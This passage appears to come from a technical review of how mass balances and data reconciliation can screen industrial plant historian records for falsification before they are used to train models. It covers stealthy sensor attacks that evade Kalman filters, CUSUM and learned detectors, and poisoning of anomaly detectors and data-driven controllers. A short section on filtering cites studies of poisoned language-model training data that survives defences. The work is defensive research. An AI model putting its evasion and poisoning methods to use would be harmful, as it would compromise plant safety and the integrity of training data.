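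Reibelt and colleagues describe a 1991 method by Darouach and Zasadzinski as equivalent to D4R, but limited to systems like the tank above, whose contents change only through recorded flows. D4R also covers systems whose next state depends on the present one in other ways, such as a tank that drains faster when it is fuller.

Several other methods for changing processes make the evidence of falsification less clear. One fits a smooth curve to each signal before reconciling, so the difference between a reading and its reconciled value is partly due to error in the curve. Another reconciles neighbouring pairs of time steps and averages the results, which then no longer satisfy the balances exactly. D4R avoids both problems and also allows for errors in the recorded control inputs, which many estimators assume are correct. An attacker has good reason to falsify these inputs because they are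 linked to valves and pumps.

### How a slow drift escapes a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the usual tool for estimating the state of a changing process. At each step it predicts the next reading from its last estimate and the recorded inputs, then moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the actual reading. The fraction it moves is the gain, which depends on how noisy the readings and the predictions are. For the tank in the example, the gain settles at about 0.25.

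Suppose someone makes the recorded contents drift upwards by 0.5 t every hour and leaves the flow records alone. Each hour the filter closes a quarter of the gap between prediction and reading, so the gap stops growing at about 2 t, where a quarter of it equals the hourly drift. Ordinary noise gives the gap a standard deviation of 5.8 t, so an alarm set on its size is unlikely to detect the drift. After 100 hours the recorded contents are 50 t too high, and the gap is still about 2 t.

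Reconciling all 100 hours together reveals the drift, because the reconciled contents can rise only by the amount the reconciled flows supply. Over the whole period, the records are out of balance by 50 t, compared with noise of 15.8 t.

Reibelt and colleagues show the same contrast in a simulation. When a false value grows slowly, the deviation from the Kalman filter's estimate keeps oscillating around zero, while the deviation from D4R's reconciled value steadily increases. They conclude that the filter makes such errors undetectable.

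That conclusion is too strong for the tank. The filter's gaps are small but biased in the same direction every hour. Over 100 hours they add up to about 3.4 standard deviations, about as much evidence as the reconciliation finds. The alarm misses the drift because it tests each gap separately. D4R's practical advantage is that it displays the accumulated error directly and doesn't require an engineer to specify in advance which sensors might be faulty.

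The comparison also used very small systems. Reibelt and colleagues used a linear model with four state variables and one sine-wave input, and plotted one of the variables. For a method that reconciles only changes between time steps, they used a network of six flows. They give no detection or false-alarm rates and leave validation on real applications to future work. The mathematics makes D4R's superiority plausible, but it remains largely unmeasured.

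*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a larger simulation, the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that control engineers use as a benchmark. The attacker adds a slowly growing error to a reactor's level reading, so the controller lets in more and more liquid. A chi-squared test, which compares each reading with a model's prediction, raises no alarm before the level passes its safety limit, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. A balance over all 34 hours would have had much more accumulated error to detect, but Azzam and colleagues did not try one.

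They propose warning operators whenever an undetected attack could push the plant into an unsafe state, even if there is no sign of an attack. The warning can also prompt operators to save controller settings and sensor data that an accident would destroy. Those copies could later help check the historian.

### Single-sample and cumulative tests on SWaT

The obvious way to catch a small, persistent error is to keep a running total. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues compared this approach with single-sample tests, which judge each reading separately, and found that the great majority of published detectors used the latter.

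A single-sample test raises an alarm when the residual r, the difference between a reading and its prediction, exceeds a threshold τ. The cumulative test they used, known as CUSUM, updates a running score:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

CUSUM raises an alarm when the running sum S passes its own threshold. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average size of an honest residual, so S normally stays near zero. An attacker who knows the single-sample threshold τ can keep every residual just below it indefinitely. Against CUSUM, the same attacker can make one larger change, but must then keep the average residual size at or below δ.

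Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. It has six stages: raw water storage, chemical pre-treatment, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis and storage of the treated water. Six industrial controllers run the plant, with six more as backups.

In the pre-treatment stage, a pump doses the water with acid to control its pH. Both tests detected a falsified pH reading. When the pump kept running while its reported status was off, only the cumulative test raised an alarm.

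The tank experiment is closer to data reconciliation because its model is a mass balance, updated every second. The controller closes the inlet when the recorded level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. To make the tank overflow, an attacker therefore has to make the recorded level at least 0.3 m too low without raising an alarm.

For this experiment, Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and its threshold. Such an attacker always stays below the threshold, so the detection rate is zero however good the detector is. They therefore measured the largest error the attacker could introduce undetected and compared it with the average time between false alarms.

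Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the single-sample test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The cumulative test prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes, or eight or nine a day, though this estimate comes from only eight hours of normal running. The cumulative test also did better on data from a large operating U.S. water utility and in a simulated power grid.

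This way of scoring detectors suits training data well because an engineer choosing a screen could use it to estimate how far a well-informed falsifier can shift the records, given the share of genuine segments the plant is willing to reject. The engineer could not learn this from a detection rate measured on a fixed set of clumsy attacks.

Urbina and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at their normal level while driving the plant to any state. A cumulative test then has no excess residuals to add up, and the same is true for any falsification that satisfies every balance.

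### How much an attacker needs to know

In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) separated the contribution of physical balances from that of statistical detectors. They simulated four attackers with different knowledge on Net1, a small benchmark model of a water distribution network. The simulated operator estimates the network's state from its sensors, tests the residuals, and separately checks that the readings satisfy the mass balance and the energy balance, which relates the pressure difference along each pipe to its flow.

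| Attacker | Knowledge | Statistical tests | Balance checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stealth | Nearby pipes and pumps, state estimator, detector settings | Designed to pass | Passes |
| Hydraulics-aware | Nearby pipes and pumps | Ignored | Passes |
| Hydraulics-unaware | State estimator, detector settings | Designed to pass | Fails |
| Random | Normal range of each sensor | Fails | Fails |

The hydraulics-unaware attacker's false readings were designed to pass the statistical detector, but they violated the mass balance by up to 400 gallons per minute (about 90 m³/h), so a simple balance check would have caught them immediately. The same check could not have caught the hydraulics-aware attacker's readings, which violated the balance by less than 10⁻⁷ gallons per minute.

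The full-stealth attacker could change three related records by up to 10% between hours 11 and 20 of a simulated day. In the first four of those hours, the attacker could not make any useful changes. Albustami and Taha suggest this was because the pump was off, so any sudden change would have triggered the detector. From hour 15 the attacker could raise both the recorded pump flow and the recorded demand. The operator's software scheduled the pumps to suit the false readings, and pumping costs rose by 7 to 15%.

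The damage increased only slightly when the attacker no longer had to evade the statistical detector, so in this network the balances restricted the attacker more than the detector did.

They restricted the size and pattern of the false values, but few records were needed. The pump draws from a reservoir, and the demand leaves the network at the junction the pump supplies. Both streams therefore connect that junction to the outside world, so by the loop rule they form an undetectable pair in the mass balance. Albustami and Taha list similar weak points around tanks and at the ends of pipes, where an attacker needs access to only two or three measurements to falsify them consistently.

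On a larger benchmark network, Net3, falsifying a pump's flow and a neighbouring demand by at most 5% for five hours raised the day's operating cost by 62.74%. That figure probably overstates the danger to a real utility. The simulated scheduler could choose any pump speed down to zero, whereas utilities usually set limits to protect the pumps and keep them efficient. The hydraulic model also included no uncertainty except sensor noise. A real attacker would know the pipes' resistance less exactly, so some of the falsification would show.

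Albustami and Taha also found that the attacker could make larger changes under a chi-squared test than under CUSUM, which agrees with Urbina and colleagues. The chi-squared test used single samples and combined all the sensors into one number, while CUSUM accumulated deviations over time and followed each sensor separately. Either difference could have made CUSUM stricter, so the result does not isolate the effect of using a cumulative test.

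### False values that average zero

A running total catches errors that are consistently too high or too low. *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) finds that, under the conditions it analyses, the best attack adds random amounts to the readings, with a carefully chosen spread and an average of zero, so the errors favour neither direction.

The simulated process has two heated reactors in series, with concentration and temperature measured in each. A Kalman filter estimates the state and a controller acts on the estimates, so false readings disturb the process itself. The attacker knows the full model and the normal variances and correlations of the process.

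The attacker tries to disrupt the plant while limiting the attack's visibility. Ye and Tang measure both by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Disruption is the divergence between the distributions of the plant's states and estimates with and without the attack, and visibility is the same measure for the sensor readings. A weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about visibility. The detector is a likelihood-ratio test between the honest and falsified distributions. No other test detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, although a real plant would not know the falsified distribution in advance.

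As λ rises and the attacker becomes more cautious, both the disruption of the state estimates and the probability of detection fall. Both drop sharply when λ goes from 6 to 7. Above about 11, raising λ further barely reduces disruption but still lowers the probability of detection. Disruption and detection both increase roughly in proportion to the number of falsified measurements.

For the same visibility, falsifying either measurement in the first reactor caused more disruption than falsifying either one in the second. This may be because the first reactor feeds the second. Within each reactor, the choice of measurement made almost no difference. A plant with a limited budget for protecting records might therefore start with those from upstream units, though two reactors are weak evidence for a general rule.

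The main lesson for stored data is to test the scatter of the imbalances as well as their average. Suppose someone adds random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 t/h to the record of F1 in the four-stream network. Averaging the segment before testing it would hide the change, because the average imbalance stays at zero however long the segment is. But the average global statistic rises from 2 to 2.6, and a test on its total over the segment would detect the change with 90% probability after about 125 independent readings.

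### Imitated and replayed signals

An attacker can also try to make false readings look normal. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, studies this with the Tennessee Eastman process, developing an approach she published with Larsen and Gollmann in 2015. She examines the veracity of data, meaning whether a reading truthfully reflects the physical quantity it describes. Ordinary computer security does not guarantee veracity. A digital signature, for example, shows that a value has not changed since the sensor signed it, but the value may have been false when it was signed.

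Larsen devised programs that imitate the noise and slower changes in a sensor's signal. Each is less than a kilobyte, small enough to run on the sensor's own microcontroller. Their output can deceive a human operator and pass basic checks on a single signal.

Krotofil therefore checks signals against one another. She notes that majority voting among duplicate sensors would not be enough, because it relies on errors being independent. Her method groups sensors whose readings normally move together and calculates the entropy of each group, a measure of how unpredictable its values are. An imitated signal may have the right noise and range but still fail to move with the other signals in its group.

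The method is easier to set up than reconciliation because it requires no balance equations or knowledge of what each sensor measures. But correlations, unlike balances, can change when the plant's operation changes.

Replaying genuine readings is simpler than imitating them. Krotofil cites Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges, as an attack that recorded sensor signals and played them back. But an attacker may not have access to every measurement.

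*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examined partial replays on two water distribution datasets. The detectors, like the one Xiao and Weng tested, raise an alarm when a neural network reconstructs a reading poorly. Replaying old values to hide an attack increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the measurements. The extra alarms arose because the replayed values did not match the untouched ones, as in Islam and colleagues' simulated power grid.

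The 95% figure applies only to crude replay. The same study also tested attackers who choose false values to fit the relations among the sensors. On data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall, the share of attack records it flagged, from 0.68 to 0.12. One version, which needed no access to the detector, used a separate neural network to make abnormal readings look normal, and it worked against three types of detector. The attacks also ran in real time on a physical testbed.

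So the number of records an attacker must control depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the values, and also on the relations being checked. These detectors had learned approximate correlations, which leave some room for physically wrong values. When the checks are exact balances, the smallest sets of records that can be falsified without detection are the same however the attacker chooses the values.

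### From live alarms to stored segments

Reibelt and colleagues note that a longer time span reduces noise in D4R, but that a live detector can use only a limited span because it has to respond to an attack quickly. A plant screening last year's records doesn't have this constraint. Over 1,000 hours, an error of 0.15 t/h in the tank's recorded inflow adds up to 150 t, compared with noise of about 45 t. Over a span that long, the smallest error the plant can detect is likely to depend more on how much miscalibration it tolerates than on noise.

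A stored segment also contains the data recorded after an attack. In the drift example, the recorded contents are 50 t too high after 100 hours. If the falsification then stops, the record drops by 50 t within an hour, which is about seven standard deviations for a single hourly balance. An operator watching live would learn of the attack only when it was over, but someone screening the segment before training a model can still reject all of it.

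The extra time also helps the falsifier. Someone editing the historian can bring the record back to its true value at 0.5 t an hour, so the sudden drop never appears. They can also search years of records for a suitable period to change, whereas Albustami and Taha's attacker had to wait four hours for a suitable moment.

Live attackers also work without knowing what will happen next. Urbina and colleagues found that actuators are harder to attack undetected than sensors, partly because the effect of an actuator attack on a power grid depends on how much electricity consumers will use in the next moment. Someone editing a stored record works with data that already includes every disturbance. If they know which tests the plant applies, they can run them on a copy and revise the false values until the segment passes.

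A plant can reduce this advantage by copying each day's readings to a system that the historian's users cannot write to. Later edits will then show up as differences between the two copies. The falsifier would have to produce consistent values before the copy is made, under much the same time pressure as the attackers in these experiments.

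## Experiments that check training data before a model learns from it

A plant needs to screen its training data only if falsified records would noticeably harm the model. In the contamination experiment mentioned earlier, Ozbek and colleagues measured that harm for eleven anomaly detectors on SWaT data. They contaminated the training data in three ways: adding random attack records, adding the attack records closest to the plant's average state, and adding random noise to some normal records. The contamination equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They set the alarm thresholds and tested the detectors on separate records that they had not contaminated.

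The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest loss across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Angle-based | Angles to 10 neighbouring records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
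| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based | Size of the nearest cluster and distance to it | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | Error in reconstructing from the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
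| Histogram | Rarity of each value taken separately | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits that isolate the record | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The four detectors that did best on clean data each lost at least 0.3. Much of the loss appeared at the smallest amount, 1% of random attack records, where the angle-based detector fell to about 0.305 and the nearest-neighbour detector to about 0.335. Even a few attack records in the training set can give later attack records close neighbours. Methods that summarise the whole training set, such as principal components, changed much less. The attack records closest to the average usually did less harm in small amounts, but at 10% they also severely weakened some of the neighbour-based detectors.

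For ten of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the SWaT data at random, so an attack record added to the training data and a test record may come from the same attack, moments apart. The experiment therefore shows how well contamination hides an attack the falsifier has already recorded. The results are relevant to someone preparing one particular attack, but they are weaker evidence about the detection of unrelated attacks.

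In an earlier experiment, the detector screened its own training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied an autoencoder that retrains periodically on recent records, leaving out any that raised an alarm. Their attacker controls one sensor and shifts its readings gradually, so that no change raises an alarm and each retraining widens the range the detector accepts. They simulated seven SWaT attacks on tank level readings. When the detector's input covered two time steps, the simpler of their two poisoning methods hid all seven attacks. When the input covered 10 to 30 time steps, the same method hid six but sometimes needed more than 30 poisoned sequences. It failed to hide an attack that lowers the recorded level by 1 mm per second.

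Lowering the alarm threshold, lengthening the window, and running two detectors with different windows each made poisoning harder. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to defeat one detector, 5 to defeat the other, and 62 to defeat both together.

A tank balance would constrain this attacker in another way, because its coefficients come from the tank's dimensions and retraining doesn't change them. Kravchik and colleagues did not include such a check.

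### Relations mined from clean records

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, directly tested a physical check that accepts or rejects a whole segment of training data before training. They used federated learning, in which several plants train a shared detector without exchanging records, but the check examines each plant's records separately, so it would work the same way at a single plant.

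A program first extracts process invariants from a clean stretch of records. One kind links a pump or valve to a flow:

r = F − f when the pump is on, and r = F when it is off

Here F is the recorded flow and f is the usual flow with the pump running. The check skips moments when the pump is switching. The other kind is a tank balance:

r = ΔL − (a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + c)

ΔL is the change in the tank's level between consecutive readings, which are five seconds apart on SWaT. The program estimates the coefficients by regression, and the constant c accounts for unmetered losses and sensor bias. In its stricter setting, the program keeps a balance only if the flows explain at least 60% of the variance in the level changes.

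To set a tolerance, Nijsse and colleagues take a second clean stretch, find the size of r that only one reading in a thousand exceeds, and multiply it by 1.5. A row, meaning all the readings taken at one moment, violates a relation if r is outside the tolerance. The check rejects a segment if more than 1% of its rows violate at least one relation.

This rule can miss a small, steady falsification because counting violations loses most of the sensitivity that a long segment offers. If r were normally distributed, the tolerance would be about 4.9 standard deviations. Someone could then shift r by about 2.6 standard deviations in every row before 1% of the rows violated the relation. The SWaT segments had 4,734 rows, about six and a half hours. With independent noise, the shift would move the average of r over such a segment by about 180 of the average's own standard deviations, so a test on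 the average would easily detect it.

### Honest, fabricated and reordered segments

The check rejected none of 25 honest segments, of which ten came from SWaT, ten from WADI and five from BATADAL, a simulated city water network. This is encouraging, but even if the segments were independent, 25 are too few to rule out a true rejection rate of up to about 11%. The margin is also narrow, since a limit of 0.5% instead of 1% would have rejected one segment, which had violations in 0.51% of its rows.

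Nijsse and colleagues then fabricated segments in which every measurement looked plausible by itself. They shifted the pump and valve records in time, shuffled them, or multiplied the flows by 1.3 without changing the tank levels. The check rejected all of these on SWaT and BATADAL. On WADI it accepted 3% of the time-shifted segments and 23.5% of those with scaled flows, because the program had found no tank balance there.

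Reordered genuine data passed the checks. Nijsse and colleagues cut stretches of genuine data into twelve pieces and put them back in a different order. As with copied data, violations can arise only at the joins. A stretch of 1,000 rows has 11 joins, and on average only 0.12 to 0.36% of the rows violated a relation.

The rule counts a tank level that jumps by half a metre in five seconds at one of those joins as one bad row, the same as a reading barely outside its tolerance. Also rejecting any segment that contains an impossible jump would catch careless reordering, but not joins placed where the levels match.

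Even a few false joins can affect a large part of the training data, because the detector in this study looks at ten consecutive rows at a time. Each join falls within nine of its windows, so 11 joins affect about 10% of them. Nijsse and colleagues did not train a detector on reordered data, so the damage is unknown. It might be greater for a learned controller than for a detector, because a controller learns the result of each action, and a false join pairs an action with the wrong result.

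### Which attacks the relations cover

Nijsse and colleagues went through the recorded attacks on two testbeds and counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows violated a relation.

| Testbed | Pump–flow relations | Tank balances | Attacks covered | Share of attack rows covered | Honest rows in violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWaT, 5 relations | 3 | 2 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
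| SWaT, 9 relations | 6 | 3 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI, 7 relations | 7 | 0 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

One of the covered SWaT attacks lowers a tank's recorded level while the metered flows are filling it. In another, the attacker switches off a pump but a standby pump keeps the water flowing, which contradicts the relation for the first pump.

Most of the rise from 10% to 82% of attack rows flagged comes from one attack, a ten-hour disturbance of the filtration stage that takes up about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack rows. The five relations missed it, while an added tank balance flagged 89% of its rows. The nine relations flagged roughly half of the rows from the other attacks. The number of attacks detected, 20 out of 35, is therefore a better summary than the share of rows. It is somewhat higher than the 13 to 16 out of 36 that mined relations flagged in an earlier audit by Cho and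 colleagues.

In WADI, consumers draw unmetered water, so the program found no usable balance. That left only the pump relations, which covered few attacks.

On a fourth testbed, HAI, which combines a boiler and steam turbine with water treatment, the program found no pump relations and only three weak balances. The check accepted every segment, including the fabricated ones. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that their method applies only to hydraulic and mass-conserving processes. That conclusion is about the mined relations, which are linear in the measurements. A boiler also obeys mass and energy balances. Where the plant has enough meters, engineers could write these balances themselves, including terms that multiply flow by temperature, which the program does not search for.

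### An attacker who satisfies the relations

Nijsse and colleagues next measured how much harm contaminated data did to a trained detector. They divided SWaT's normal record among ten simulated plants. For three of the plants, they mixed recorded attacks into the training data as if the attacks were normal operation, to make the shared detector overlook them.

A more capable attacker, who knows every relation and tolerance, changes the false sensor readings by roughly the smallest amount that satisfies the relations, without changing the pump or valve states. With nine relations, the check accepted 3 of 60 contaminated segments before this adjustment and 38 (63%) after it. With five relations, it accepted 24 before and 51 after.

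The adjustment also made the contamination less harmful. The table shows average results over 20 runs with nine relations, when the shared detector was a plain average of the participating plants' models.

| Training data | Targeted attack rows flagged | F1 over all test records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest plants only | 19.8% | 0.771 |
| Recorded attacks added | 13.3% | 0.773 |
| Attacks adjusted to satisfy the relations | 17.1% | 0.770 |
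| Adjusted attacks, after the check | 18.6% | 0.770 |

Overall F1 hardly changed in any of these cases, so an engineer watching only that score would have missed the damage. The damage was small in absolute terms, because even the detector trained on unfalsified data flagged only about a fifth of the targeted rows.

Across five ways of combining the plants' models, the adjustment alone removed about 55% of the damage and the full check removed 78%, with a 95% interval of 57 to 97%. These percentages exclude runs in which the contamination did less than one percentage point of damage. The full check removed 19 to 40% of the damage when it rejected none of the three attackers and 75 to 86% when it rejected one. With only five relations, the full check had no statistically significant benefit over the adjustment alone.

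Making the contamination satisfy the relations weakens it, because the attack it is meant to hide violates them. For a detector to miss a falling level reading in a filling tank, its training data should contain that pattern. Each correction moves the data away from the pattern, so the detector learns to accept something other than the later attack. Some of the harm remains because measurements outside the relations keep their original attack values, and because an attack that violates none of the relations needs no correction.

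In one adjusted segment, a flow meter read −62 m³/h. SWaT produces about five gallons of water a minute, or 1.1 m³/h, so the reading corresponds to a reverse flow about 55 times the plant's output. The segment passed the check because it satisfied the relations closely enough and the check had no rule against impossible values.

A range check that rejects negative flows would have caught it. The tank receives 100 t/h while the plant draws 80 t/h. Suppose someone wants its recorded contents to fall by 120 t/h. If they leave the outflow record at 80 t/h, they must record an inflow of −40 t/h to satisfy the balance, and the check rejects that value. With the check in place, they can make the contents appear to fall by at most 80 t/h unless they also falsify the outflow.

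The 63% acceptance rate therefore probably overstates how well this attacker would do against a sensible screen. But an attacker who knew the permitted ranges could also keep the data within them, and Nijsse and colleagues did not measure how many segments would then pass or how much harm those segments would do. They also did not test an attacker who searches for the most damaging data that satisfy the relations. They describe that attacker as a stronger threat, so the 78% may not hold against it.

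### How far the results carry

Nijsse and colleagues obtained the nine relations by relaxing the program's settings after the five relations had missed the ten-hour attack, and they then measured coverage on the same set of attacks. The result shows that additional balances can help, but the size of the improvement needs to be confirmed on attacks that were not used to choose them.

The check is also simpler than data reconciliation because it tests each relation separately and ignores the relative precision of the meters. It therefore cannot combine several small imbalances into stronger evidence the way the global test does. Full reconciliation on the same data might detect more of the small falsifications.

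All the relations and tolerances come from records that Nijsse and colleagues assume are honest. Any falsification present throughout those records would become part of the constant c or widen the tolerance. The honest SWaT segments also came from the same week as the records used to find the relations. Between that week and the attack recordings, the plant's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations, so Nijsse and colleagues excluded them. Flow and level meters may drift less, but a week of data cannot show how often the check would reject honest segments after a year of wear, maintenance and recalibration.

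### What other fields have learned about filtering

Machine learning researchers have studied similar filters for years, mostly on images and text. Their results help explain why it matters that a balance's coefficients come from outside the data.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared filters fixed in advance with filters fitted to the data they are meant to clean. Both kinds discard examples too far from their class average. They tested the filters on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with poisoned examples added equal to 30% of the clean data. With the fixed filter, the error rate stayed at or below 4% against every attack they tried, and they calculated an approximate upper bound of 7% for any attack. With the fitted filter, the error rate reached 40% because the poisoned examples shifted the class averages and therefore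 the range of examples the filter accepted.

The fixed filter was an idealisation because it used the true class averages, which nobody knows in practice. Mass balances come closer to this ideal because falsified records can't change their coefficients. But the noise levels, tolerances and mined relations in a screen are fitted to data, so falsified records can change them, just as they can change the fitted filter.

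Even with a fixed filter, poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate on a collection of film reviews from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features, which an attacker can alter without moving an example far from its class average. The process-plant counterpart is a network with many meters and few independent balances.

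Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade filters. They tested five common filters, including one that flags data outside the main directions of variation, much like the principal-component test. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%. Existing attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed, so testing against those alone would have made the filters look more effective than they were.

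Koh and colleagues' attacks worked partly because they placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and none looked unusual. The researchers observe that anomaly detectors are suited to independent errors, whereas an attacker can coordinate them. Gross error detection has the same weakness. The numerical results do not transfer to plants, because the experiments added new examples to the training data of simple two-class classifiers and the attacker knew the test data.

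Later work has not solved the problem. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a study of language models, discarding the half of the training data that the model fitted worst removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues created poisoned text that survived 11 defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. They recommend auditing the model after training in addition to screening the data.

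Checking the model can miss poisoning too. Nijsse and colleagues tested seven rules for combining models from different plants. Most of the rules were designed to limit or reject suspicious changes, but four of the seven accepted 73 to 100% of the changes learned from poisoned records. The physical check could not detect participants who trained on honest data and then tampered with the model.

Newer filters do better in some settings. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for patterns shared by groups of image-and-text examples, and it suppressed a range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations. Its developers call it a useful defence, not a guarantee, and list attackers who adapt to it as one of its limits.

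Many filters compare new data with a small set of examples verified as clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), an earlier study found that five such filters failed when less than 1% of the clean set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random with a single poisoned image among 100. *SAGE* instead uses a verified set that includes examples labelled as poisoned. Few plants have confirmed falsifications, but their maintenance records may document meter faults that could partly substitute for them.

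### Soft sensors and learned controllers

The models in the plant experiments above were all anomaly detectors. No one appears to have published an experiment that used a balance check to screen training data for a soft sensor or a learned controller and measured how much damage the check prevented.

The usual preparation of soft-sensor data does not fill that gap. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey of industrial practice, describes engineers removing outliers and missing values before training. If the soft sensor's estimates are poor, they look for causes such as sensor failures, transmission problems, shutdowns and upsets. These steps suit accidental errors, but falsification with plausible values may not produce outliers.

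The benefit that Nijsse and colleagues found may also be smaller for soft sensors. Their attacker had to hide an attack that violated the relations, and changing it to satisfy them undermined its aim. Someone poisoning a soft sensor can choose a falsification that satisfies the relations from the start. Suppose a plant with the four-stream network trains a soft sensor to estimate F3 from the feed, after someone has moved 10 t/h from the recorded F3 to the recorded F2. The altered records satisfy the mass balances without weakening the attack. The soft sensor learns that F3 is 30% of the feed instead of 40%, so its estimates are a quarter too low.

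Researchers have shown, at least in theory and simulation, that falsified data can lead to controllers that destabilise a process. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, which they describe as the first analysis of its kind, Russo and Proutiere (2021) found that very small changes to recorded data could make a controlled system unstable. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for linear processes in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. Without knowing the process equations or the controller design method, an attacker can edit the stored process states so that any controller designed to stabilise the process in the records will destabilise the real one.

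The edited states still look like the output of a linear process, so a model fitted to them would show nothing odd, but a balance with known coefficients could expose the edit. If a tank is 10 t above its target level and its inflow equals its outflow, it should still be 10 t above the target an hour later. The weakest edit for which Digge and colleagues guarantee instability would make the tank appear to go to 30 t above the target or 10 t below it. Either is a discrepancy of 20 t, provided that the flow records have not been falsified too. A check against a relation mined from the edited records would show no discrepancy, because the relation would include the false behaviour. Digge and colleagues did not test a balance check, so this is only a calculation for one simple case.

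Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, show why outside knowledge of this kind is necessary. They prove that a falsified dataset can be identical to the unfalsified records of a different process. No detector that uses only the dataset can distinguish the two cases with certainty, even given that few measurements are false. Redundant sensors help again once the engineer knows how the readings depend on the state of the process, and balances provide part of that knowledge.

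In the remedy proposed by Shinohara and colleagues, the controller at first uses only historical measurements that nobody could have altered. Meanwhile, it learns from new readings how these trusted measurements determine the others. It then recalculates the old untrusted records and compares the results with the database. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, and their proofs assume a linear process, no measurement noise and unfalsified new readings. A plant that had recently secured its meters could try the same comparison on older data if the process had not changed since those data were recorded.

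## Screening the records of an operating plant

Most of the evidence so far comes from testbeds and simulations with known layouts and short histories. An operating plant's historian may hold ten years of data, collected through repairs, shutdowns and equipment changes. Genuine records often fail a balance, so an engineer looking for falsified segments has to know what else can cause an imbalance.

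### Why honest records fail

Stanley found one cause of gross errors soon after he put reconciliation into service at a chemical plant. Operators had shut down one of two parallel towers, but its flow meters did not read zero. He also says meter bias, whether constant or slowly drifting, is very common. A meter can also read low because the flow exceeds its range. If it stops at 110 t/h while the true flow is 118 t/h, the recorded flow is 8 t/h too low.

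Plants do not record every movement of material. *Data Reconciliation for Industrial Processes* (Krishnan-Dumitrescu, El Osta and Laigneau, 2008) describes software that calculates a daily mass balance for a whole plant. Pipes and tanks can connect in so many ways that engineers cannot model every route in advance, so the software adds a temporary flow whenever it detects a movement. Users add others by hand for movements the plant did not record. A leak affects the balance in the same way as an unrecorded movement.

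Flows also vary, and Bagajewicz notes that no process is truly steady. He cites proofs that averaging the readings introduces no error in linear systems that hold no material, and that the errors can be small in systems that do. These errors come mainly from stored material that nobody measures, such as the liquid at the bottom of a column.

Unsynchronized clocks cause a similar mismatch. If the controller that records the branch flows timestamps them 10 minutes late and the feed suddenly rises by 12 t/h, the splitter will appear to receive 2 t more than it sends out over those 10 minutes.

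Historian compression is harder to notice. To save space, many historians store a new reading only when it differs from the last stored value by more than a set amount. A common refinement, swinging-door compression, stores a value only when a straight line from the last stored point can no longer pass within a set tolerance of every reading since. The historian fills the times in between by interpolating or by repeating the last stored value.

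In the four-stream network, suppose a filter removes most of the meters' noise and the historian ignores changes smaller than 1 t/h. The feed rises by 1.5 t/h, of which 0.9 goes to F2 and 0.6 to F3. The historian stores the new values of F1 and F4 but not those of F2 and F3. The imbalances are 1.5 t/h at the splitter and −1.5 t/h at the mixer, the same as a branch meter reading 1.5 t/h low would produce. They last until a branch flow changes enough for the historian to store it, so averaging does not remove them.

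Compression also makes the meters look less noisy than they are. If an engineer estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h from compressed records when the true value is 1 t/h, a global test at the 5% level will reject about 47% of genuine uncompressed readings.

The length of the window helps separate these causes. The table gives the average imbalance each would produce at the splitter, with one independent reading an hour.

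| Cause | 1 hour (t/h) | 1 day (t/h) | 1 week (t/h) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clock 10 minutes late, one rise of 12 t/h | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 12 t of material stored during the window | 12 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
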